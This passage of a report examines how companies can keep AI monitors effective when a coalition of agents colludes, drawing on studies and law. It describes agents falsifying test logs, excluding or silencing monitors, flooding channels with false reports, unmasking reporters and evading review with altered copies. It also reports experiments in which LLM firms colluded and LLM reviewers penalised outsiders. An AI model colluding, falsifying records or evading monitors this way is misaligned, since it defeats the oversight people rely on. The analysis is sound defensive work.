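In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in a phone survey of workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They asked workers whether their direct supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the survey tool automatically recorded two answers in ten as complaints, whatever the worker said, and still recorded every real complaint. A manager who saw a leaked complaint therefore couldn't be sure that the worker had made it.

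| Type of complaint | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with automatic complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The increases don't include the automatic complaints. Since the researchers knew how many answers the tool had changed, they could estimate the share of workers who meant to complain as (recorded share − 0.2)/0.8. If 28 percent of the records are complaints, for example, about 10 percent of workers meant to complain. A company could use the same method to estimate how common misconduct is among its agents without knowing which agents reported it.

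Boudreau and colleagues also tried collecting less identifying information and having interviewers build more rapport with workers. Neither significantly increased reporting on its own. If AI agents responded the same way, hiding a reporter's name would encourage reporting less than letting the reporter plausibly deny having made a report.

The channel must add the false complaints itself. In older surveys, respondents rolled a die in private and had to answer "yes" on certain numbers, but Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that people often gave the safer answer, "no". If too few people follow the instruction, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. The supervisor should also tell the whole group, including A, B and C, that some inquiries are random, because offenders who don't know this will retaliate anyway.

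The study is strong evidence that deniability can encourage people to report, but weaker evidence that it would encourage AI agents. The workers had jobs and reputations to lose, and they reported harm done to them, while D would report misconduct it had witnessed.

### False and malicious reports

One way to guard against false reports is to wait until a second agent confirms them, but in Boudreau and colleagues' data, a rule that required two complaints would have ignored most of the affected teams. Among teams with at least one worker who reported threats, only 17 percent had a second worker who did. The figure was 14 percent for physical harassment and 8 percent for sexual harassment.

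Combining accusations can also weaken them. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model witnesses who risk retaliation. If the punishment is severe and a court adds up accusations to decide whether somebody committed at least one offence, the reports can become almost uninformative. Offenders' choices make the witnesses' information negatively correlated, so a witness who has seen an offence has less reason to expect another witness to support the report. In the payment-software group, a rule that counted complaints would also favour the coalition, because A, B and C can always produce three matching complaints against the monitor, while D may be the only witness against A.

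A safer rule is to treat a report as a reason to investigate, never as proof. A false report then wastes an inquiry but doesn't get an honest agent excluded. The rule is also necessary when some complaints or inquiries are random, because those aren't evidence that anyone has done wrong.

A coalition could still flood the channel with false reports. Suppose D sends ten true reports in 100 days, and A, B and C send 30 false ones on other days. Under the 80 and 20 percent policy, the expected number of inquiries rises from 26 to 44, of which eight follow true reports. If the supervisor has time for only 26 inquiries and chooses them at random from the 44, fewer than five will follow true reports on average.

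The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), offers some useful rules for this problem. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports, even if they were mistaken, and requires penalties only for those who knowingly report false information. Countries may let authorities prioritize serious cases when many reports arrive, and close repetitive reports that add nothing important.

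It is harder to establish what an AI agent knew, so an investigator could instead check whether the agent had seen records that contradicted its claim. D might reasonably report a missing test run if it didn't know that the supervisor had approved the omission, but A could not reasonably file a complaint that its own logs disproved.

If each agent used one pseudonym for all its reports, an investigator could count each agent's false reports and find repeat liars without opening the vault. But anyone who gained access to the case files could also compare D's reports and work out which agent had seen all the events in them.

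### Privacy and lone witnesses

A report can expose people who have done nothing wrong. D's evidence might include customers' payment details. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to extract privileged information. D could reduce both risks by sending only the change number and the location of the test log, both of which the supervisor can look up.

Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users as a separate problem of confidentiality. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack and a smart house that detects a teenager's marijuana smoke. They say it isn't clear what the machine should do even in the first case, and they favour very strong privacy protection at home. A workplace agent may have fewer private conversations to protect, but a company that tells its agents to report everything suspicious will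 also collect information about its human staff.

Pseudonyms don't protect a reporter when only one agent could have known what the report contains. In Slavkovik and colleagues' mechanism, sealing changes the agent's name but not the time, context, evidence or message. If D alone reviewed a change, a report about that change identifies D to anyone who knows who reviewed it. A could also identify the reporter by showing D and E different false results and seeing which one the supervisor asks about.

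The supervisor can make such inferences harder by checking a batch of changes that includes the suspicious one and asking A only about what the check finds. Giving more agents access to the test logs would help too. If four agents could have seen the false result and A has no other clue, A has a one-in-four chance of guessing which one reported it. A coalition might exclude all four, but in the earlier cartel example it would lose 20 a round by doing so, more than the 12 it gained from colluding.

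### What European law protects

The European Union's directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels, and requires member states to set up independent external ones. The recipient normally has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, although external authorities can take six months in justified cases. Unlike an agent on Slavkovik and colleagues' ladder, a person may go straight to an external authority even if the matter isn't urgent. People can also go public in some cases, for example if they have reason to believe the authority is colluding with the offender.

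The duty of confidentiality covers any information from which others could deduce the reporter's identity, so it also protects a reporter who was the only witness. The directive also bans many kinds of retaliation, including close equivalents of all four forms of exclusion.

| Form of exclusion | Retaliation that the directive bans |
|---|---|
| Expulsion | Suspension or dismissal |
| Blocking | Ostracism |
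| Passing over | Transfer of duties |
| Discrediting | Harm to reputation or a negative performance assessment |

None of this protects D, because the directive defines a reporting person as a natural person, meaning a human being. Under the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the directive also covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, but it still protects only the "persons" who make them. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

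The directive may protect a human who passes on D's findings. If the supervisor reported A's false test results to an authority, the supervisor could qualify, provided that the misconduct broke EU law in an area the directive covers, such as financial services or network security. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether the same protection extends to people who delegate whistleblowing to an AI agent. They also call for the law to settle who would be liable if the agent wrongly disclosed something.

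Protection for humans also has gaps. Each EU member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. NEIWA (2026), a network of public authorities that handle whistleblowing, has asked the European Commission to make acceptance compulsory. All 27 member states had passed laws to implement the directive by April 2026, but Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found none of them fully compliant.

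A company could still copy parts of this system for its agents. The European Commission's tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act lets people answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. A similar arrangement would help D, because the supervisor may need to ask which log to check.

The directive's rule on proof would also be useful. Once people show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove they had good reason. If A, B and C persuaded the group to expel D, a similar rule would require them to justify the expulsion. The supervisor would have to demand a justification for every expulsion, because demanding one only when the expelled agent had made a report would reveal that agent as the reporter.

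## Rules that keep monitors connected

Hiding who sent a report does little to protect a monitor, because the whole group knows the monitor's job. To keep a monitor working, the company needs rules that the three agents recording false test results (A, B and C) can't get around or use against the monitor. Each rule prevents some forms of exclusion but not others.

### Control of membership from outside

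A group can't vote a monitor out if only someone outside the group can remove it. Idowu and colleagues call this separating oversight from operation, and they apply it to people as well as agents. For example, the team that trains agents to perform well shouldn't also decide what counts as a sign of collusion. In the payment-software group, votes on membership wouldn't apply to the monitor, and only the supervisor could switch it off.

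The best evidence that this helps comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Their study covered 473 factories, about half of which switched to a system with four changes:

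1. Each factory had to use an auditor chosen at random and couldn't dismiss it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, and the factories also reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher readings under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest auditors. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed.

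Gujarat's auditors wanted repeat business, which an AI monitor may not care about. But a company could create the same conflict of interest by rating the monitor on feedback from the agents it watches.

Outside control fails if the person who holds it also benefits from the misconduct. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of releases may have as much incentive as A to remove the monitor. Outside control also prevents only expulsion, so the other agents can still refuse to answer the monitor's questions.

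### Access enforced by software

The software that runs the agents can give the monitor the test logs directly, so that A can't block access by refusing to share them. An instruction to share logs is weaker because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, instructions make an action more or less likely but can't stop an agent from taking it. Even a system that checks actions against the rules can't guarantee compliance unless every action has to go through the check before taking effect.

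Some rules depend on earlier events. To forbid A from changing a log after the monitor has requested it, the software has to record the request. Other rules involve several agents. For example, A might write a false log, B summarise it, and C attach the summary to a release. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that traces such dependencies across agents, so a company could stop C's release because of what A did two steps earlier.

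Blocking is especially hard to forbid because it often consists of doing nothing. Many systems can only allow or deny actions that agents propose. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that this is too limited for groups of agents and proposes rules based on deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. With such rules, a company could require A to answer the monitor within an hour and hold back A's releases until it does, although no software can ensure that the answer is true.

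Enforced access helps little if the records are false. A, B and C record passes for tests that nobody ran, so the test system, rather than the agents, should write the logs. The coalition could also move its work to a channel that the software doesn't cover, or gain administrator permissions and change the rules.

### An experiment with enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared enforced rules with written ones in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products and decided every round how much of each to produce. The price of a product was

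P = α − Q/β,

where Q is the firms' total output of that product, α is the price at zero output, and β determines how quickly the price falls. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other.

The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product were, compared with what independent, profit-maximising firms would do. They then sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). They ran the market under three conditions:

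- With no rules, the firms simply tried to maximise profit.
- With a written prohibition, each firm's instructions also banned collusion and warned that somebody might be monitoring its decisions.
- With enforced rules, the firms faced penalties set out in a public "governance graph". This is a file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and finally suspended, and it could regain good standing by changing its conduct.

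Two ordinary programs, the Oracle and the Controller, enforced the graph. The Oracle searched public market data for signs of collusion. The Controller imposed a penalty only if the graph allowed it, and recorded the penalty in a log that could be added to but not changed. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round. The table shows the results of 90 runs under each condition.

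| Measure | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it (an average tier of 3.60, compared with 2.93). The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The Controller also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

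Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect by saying that penalties deter collusion when the expected loss from them is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, which is the same comparison as in the earlier cartel example.

The most useful feature for a monitor is that the Controller can take only the steps the graph lists. If the graph has no step that lets agents remove a monitor, they can't remove it even by unanimous vote.

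The experiment is good evidence that enforcement works better than a written ban, but it may overstate the difference. The Oracle penalised specialisation and concentration, which also determined a run's tier, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid the patterns the Oracle checked for. Under the enforced rules, each firm also received a notice of its status every round, often with advice to diversify, and the design can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the fines.

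The researchers didn't test any attack on the enforcer. The firms could only choose quantities and write notes to themselves, so they couldn't edit the graph, disable the Controller or feed the Oracle false data. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave tests for loopholes to future work. The firms also had no monitoring agent to exclude.

### Several paths to the monitor

Blocking fails if messages can reach the monitor by another route. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that when up to f members of a network may drop or alter messages, 2f + 1 independent routes are enough for the receiver to identify the correct message. Independent routes share no member except the sender and the receiver, so each dishonest member can spoil only one. At least f + 1 correct copies therefore arrive and outnumber the false ones.

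With three colluders, agent D would need seven routes to the monitor. Under the method in *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024), the monitor would accept a message as soon as the same version had arrived by four independent routes, since A, B and C can control at most three. If D signed the message with a cryptographic key, the coalition could still drop copies but couldn't alter them unnoticed, so D would need only four routes.

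If D sends a report through seven colleagues, those colleagues may include A, B and C. Encryption would hide the contents from them, but they would still know that D had written to the monitor. Multiple routes therefore suit routine information better than whistleblowing. For instance, the test system and the release system could each send its own record of every change to the monitor, without involving any agent.

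Routes that look independent may have a common weakness. Suppose the coalition has a 5 percent chance of cutting each of three routes on a given day. If the routes are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 8,000. If one administrator account controls them all, that chance is 5 percent.

Another approach lets agents ignore peers they distrust without splitting the group. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which each agent scores its contacts' answers and ignores up to F of those it scores below its own. Whether the group stays connected depends on the network's robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate subgroups, at least one contains an agent with r or more contacts outside its own subgroup. If the network is (F + 1)-robust, at least one agent can still reach all the others.

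With this method, the stronger honest agents' accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at about 80 percent in groups of seven that included one attacker and two agents running on a weaker model. Their accuracy fell to between 41 and 50 percent under an older method that relies on each agent's stated confidence.

But the guarantee doesn't protect any particular agent. The network would still meet the condition if the other nine agents all ignored the monitor and nobody else. A company would need a separate rule that agents can't ignore messages from the monitor.

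Extra connections have drawbacks too. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups with more agents and more links generally coped better with disturbances, but *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that a group's network structure and shared memory also determine how fast an attack spreads and how hard it is to contain. One-way links to the monitor would reduce this risk by preventing A from changing the monitor's files, although A could still plant misleading text in the records the monitor reads.

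### Drawing reviewers by lot

Drawing reviewers by lot prevents A from passing over an honest reviewer. Suppose ten agents could review a change, and only two of them are honest. If the software draws three, the chance that none is honest is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent. There is therefore a 53 percent chance of at least one honest reviewer. In general, if the software draws k reviewers from N candidates, h of whom are honest, the chance is

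1 − C(N − h, k)/C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from N.

| Reviewers drawn | Chance of at least one honest reviewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 9 | 100% |

A coalition that chooses its own reviewers can exclude honest agents from any review with up to eight reviewers. Drawing reviewers by lot also makes the risk to the coalition grow each time it cheats. If the software draws three new reviewers for each of five untested changes, the chance that no honest agent reviews any of them is about 2 percent.

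One honest reviewer helps only if a single objection can affect the outcome. If the group approves changes by majority, at least two of the three reviewers must be honest, and the chance of that is less than 7 percent. But if one objection is enough to reject a change, a dishonest reviewer can block honest work. A better rule would send any disputed change to the supervisor.

If A can withdraw a change after seeing who will review it, it could also resubmit the change until it gets three dishonest reviewers, which would take about two attempts on average. The company should therefore keep the same reviewers when an agent resubmits a change.

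#### Evidence from peer review

Academic conferences face a similar problem when researchers agree to approve one another's papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences with up to 10,000 reviewers and used the same formula to calculate the chance that an ally reviews a paper. With random assignment among 10,000 reviewers, a 20-member ring got only 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion. Many conferences let reviewers bid for papers, and when the simulated conference granted 30 percent of bids to review an ally's paper, the figure rose to 71 percent.

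Giving reviewers' preferences even a small role in assignments can undo the benefit of choosing reviewers by lot. If a paper's author has m allies, and each ally's bid to review it succeeds with probability π, the chance that at least one reviews the paper is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however many other reviewers there are. If B and C both asked to review A's change, and each had a 30 percent chance of getting it, at least one of them would review it 51 percent of the time.

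A large pool makes it harder for a few colluders to meet, but it also lowers the chance of drawing an honest agent when there are only a few. If two of 20 candidates are honest, rather than two of ten, three draws include an honest agent only 28 percent of the time.

The coalition may also be able to influence who is in the reviewer pool. Li and colleagues simulated a rule that allowed only agents with accepted papers to review. When agents could both collude and mark down rivals' papers, 77 percent of ring members kept their right to review, compared with 63 percent of the others. A, B and C might be able to get honest agents disqualified if a company drew reviewers only from agents with good ratings.

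Language-model agents in a ring marked down outsiders more often than other reviewers did. Under one set of rules, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so at 75 percent of opportunities, compared with 12 percent for other reviewers. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30 and 13 percent. Ring members had a reason to do this because they were instructed to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. But when told to count only their own papers, they still did it more often than other reviewers (39 against 12 percent for DeepSeek and 26 against 15 percent for Qwen). The outsiders were competitors rather than monitors, but the result suggests that belonging to a coalition can by itself make agents treat outsiders worse.

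Random assignment may also weaken the trust between colluders. In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) simulated strangers who agree online to bid for each other's papers. Limiting the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper cut the success rate of the strongest form of collusion from 67 to 31 percent, while keeping almost 97 percent of the match between reviewers' expertise and papers. Banning two people from reviewing each other's papers barely reduced the success rate, because a group can get around the ban by adding a third member.

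In this model, a colluder can't see whether a partner really bid, so it can only drop a partner who fails to get its papers too many times. Without the limit, the threshold for dropping a partner had to be between about 2.1 and 6.0 failures, so three, four or five would work. A lower threshold would punish partners for bad luck, and a higher one wouldn't deter cheating. With the limit, the threshold had to be at least 6.2 and at most 5.4, so no threshold would work.

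#### Who should draw the lots

Trusted software should make the draw, because language models are poor at choosing at random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1 percent of customer requests, chosen at random, for human review. Three selected hardly any. GPT-6 Sol came close to the target, but its choices were predictable. In one test of 1,008 requests, it selected 17, all from the 18 with identification numbers in the lowest 1 percent of the possible range. If a model selected changes this way and A could choose its own change's identification number, A could avoid review without lowering the overall review rate.

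When each request came with a random number, each of the four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review, so the test provides little evidence of how reliably the models would act on rare selections. Having the software itself assign the reviewers would be safer.

### When a monitor disappears or falls silent

A company can also require an outside review whenever a monitor loses its position or stops reporting. This makes it harder for a coalition to benefit from excluding a monitor, though it doesn't prevent the exclusion.

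US-listed companies must follow a rule of this kind when they change auditors. According to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a company must disclose the change within four business days, whether the auditor resigned, refused to stand for reelection or was dismissed. Under SEC guidance, the company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's stated reasons. A similar rule for agents would require the software to collect a final statement from the monitor and copy its records before anyone could switch the monitor off.

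An alert about a monitor's removal works only if the recipient can reinstate the monitor. US inspectors general investigate misconduct within federal agencies, and by law the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that President Trump fired 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate those who sued. According to CBS News, she noted that he could remove them again after giving notice and reasons. The company could make it impossible to remove an AI monitor until an outside reviewer approves.

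Agents can silence a monitor without formally removing it. If the supervisor relies on an evening report, the monitor can be missing for almost a day before anyone notices. An automatic hourly signal would reduce that to an hour. But a blocked monitor would still send the signal, so the supervisor also needs to know how much work the monitor is doing. If it normally examines 40 changes a day and suddenly examines 12, other agents may be withholding logs or bypassing it.

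Most alerts will probably have innocent causes. If technical faults silence the monitor once a month and a coalition does so once a year, 12 of 13 alerts will come from faults, and the supervisor may start to ignore the alerts.

The company could pause all releases until the monitor returns, so that it doesn't have to rely on the supervisor's attention. Because the company scores A, B and C on their releases, silencing the monitor would hurt their scores. However, anyone could then stop the company's work by attacking the monitor, and each technical fault would add to the pressure to drop the rule.

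### Rotating monitors

Rotation is mainly a defence against capture. Idowu and colleagues suggest periodically changing both the agents that oversee a group and the model versions they run on. A new monitor has no history with A, so it has less reason to protect A as a helpful colleague. Rotation offers little protection against exclusion, because the new monitor faces the same coalition.

Evidence from Gujarat suggests that rotating auditors isn't enough on its own. Even before the experiment, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, but factories could still choose and pay the next auditor, and false reports were common.

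The drawback of frequent rotation is that a new monitor takes time to learn how the group works. Suppose a monitor is ineffective in its first week and has a 5 percent chance of being captured by the end of each week, including the first. The table shows how often the group would have an effective, honest monitor.

| Weeks between rotations | Share of weeks with an effective, honest monitor |
|---|---|
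| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 12 | 68% |
| 26 | 53% |

In this example, rotating every seven weeks works best. If the new monitor instead spent its first week studying the logs while the old one kept working, the figure for seven weeks would rise to 82 percent, and shorter intervals would work even better. The supervisor could also compare the two monitors' reports during the overlap. If only the new monitor reports A's false results, the old one may have been captured.

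Two monitors that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so it helps to change the model when rotating monitors. The software should set the rotation dates, since a coalition that controlled them could disguise an expulsion as a routine change.

### Removing a bad monitor

Somebody must be able to replace a monitor, because it may flood the supervisor with false alarms, protect the coalition or obey an attacker. One reasonable arrangement would let the supervisor propose a removal but require approval from somebody who gains nothing from faster releases, such as the company's security team. Other agents could submit evidence but not make the decision.

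| Suspected problem | Evidence for removal | What to do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent mistakes | An outside check of its alerts and of the offences it missed | Keep it running and have a second monitor check its alerts |
| Capture | It repeatedly ignores clear offences, especially by the same agents | Start a second monitor with the same access |
| Compromise by an attacker | It does things outside its job, such as changing code | Cut it off at once and start a replacement from a trusted copy |

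Missed offences are hard to find with random checks when offences are rare. In the first section's example, a monitor flagged 59 of 1,000 changes and missed one of the ten offences. Randomly checking 100 of the 941 unflagged changes would have only about an 11 percent chance of finding the missed offence.

Planting offences is more efficient. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. The supervisor could plant ten false test results. A monitor that normally catches 90 percent of offences would miss five or more in only about one in 600 such sets of ten, so missing that many would be strong evidence of a problem. Some planted results should appear to come from A, because a captured monitor might report everyone except its accomplices. But A might notice a result it didn't record and warn the monitor.

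These tests can also protect a good monitor from being discredited. If the supervisor publishes the results, A can't easily persuade other agents that the monitor's alerts are worthless. False claims failed in a similar way in Colosseum once agents could check them against a reliable record.

Even a justified removal should be recorded. When the SEC barred the auditing firm BF Borgers from practising before it, the firm's clients still had to report that they had changed auditors. According to the SEC statement reproduced by Securities Lawyer 101, they could note that the firm was barred instead of including its letter about the reasons for the change. A company could likewise disregard a compromised monitor's final statement but tell the outside reviewer about the removal.

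### Agents that change identity

Many of these rules assume that the company knows which agent is which. But a banned agent can return as a slightly altered copy with a clean record, and Idowu and colleagues point out that no accepted standard defines how much an agent must change to count as a new one.

A digital fingerprint solves only part of this problem. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues identify each version of their governance graph by a digest, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. The company could store the digest of its approved monitor and block any other version from starting, which would stop A from replacing the monitor with a tampered copy of the same name. But A's developer can give A a new digest by changing a single parameter. A record of misconduct should therefore be attached to the developer or owner responsible for an agent,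 so that it applies to every copy.

Digests are also of limited use for commercial models, which usually run on the provider's computers. Only one of the six models that Ezaki and colleagues tested had a dated version in its name. A provider could update the model behind a monitor without the company noticing, so the company should repeat its tests with planted offences from time to time.

Copies of an agent can also skew a random draw. If A's developer added ten copies of A to a pool of ten reviewers, two of them honest, the chance that three randomly chosen reviewers include an honest one would fall from 53 to 28 percent. The software can prevent this by allowing each owner only one place in the draw.

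A company could also put every new agent on probation before it can review or vote. This would delay a disguised version of A, but it would also delay honest newcomers. In Li and colleagues' simulation, only agents with accepted papers could review. Established agents' acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' when everyone was honest, and 2.7 points higher when agents could collude and mark down rivals. A company that uses probation should therefore exempt the monitors its supervisor appoints. Otherwise, A, B and C would have no effective monitor during the probation that follows each rotation.
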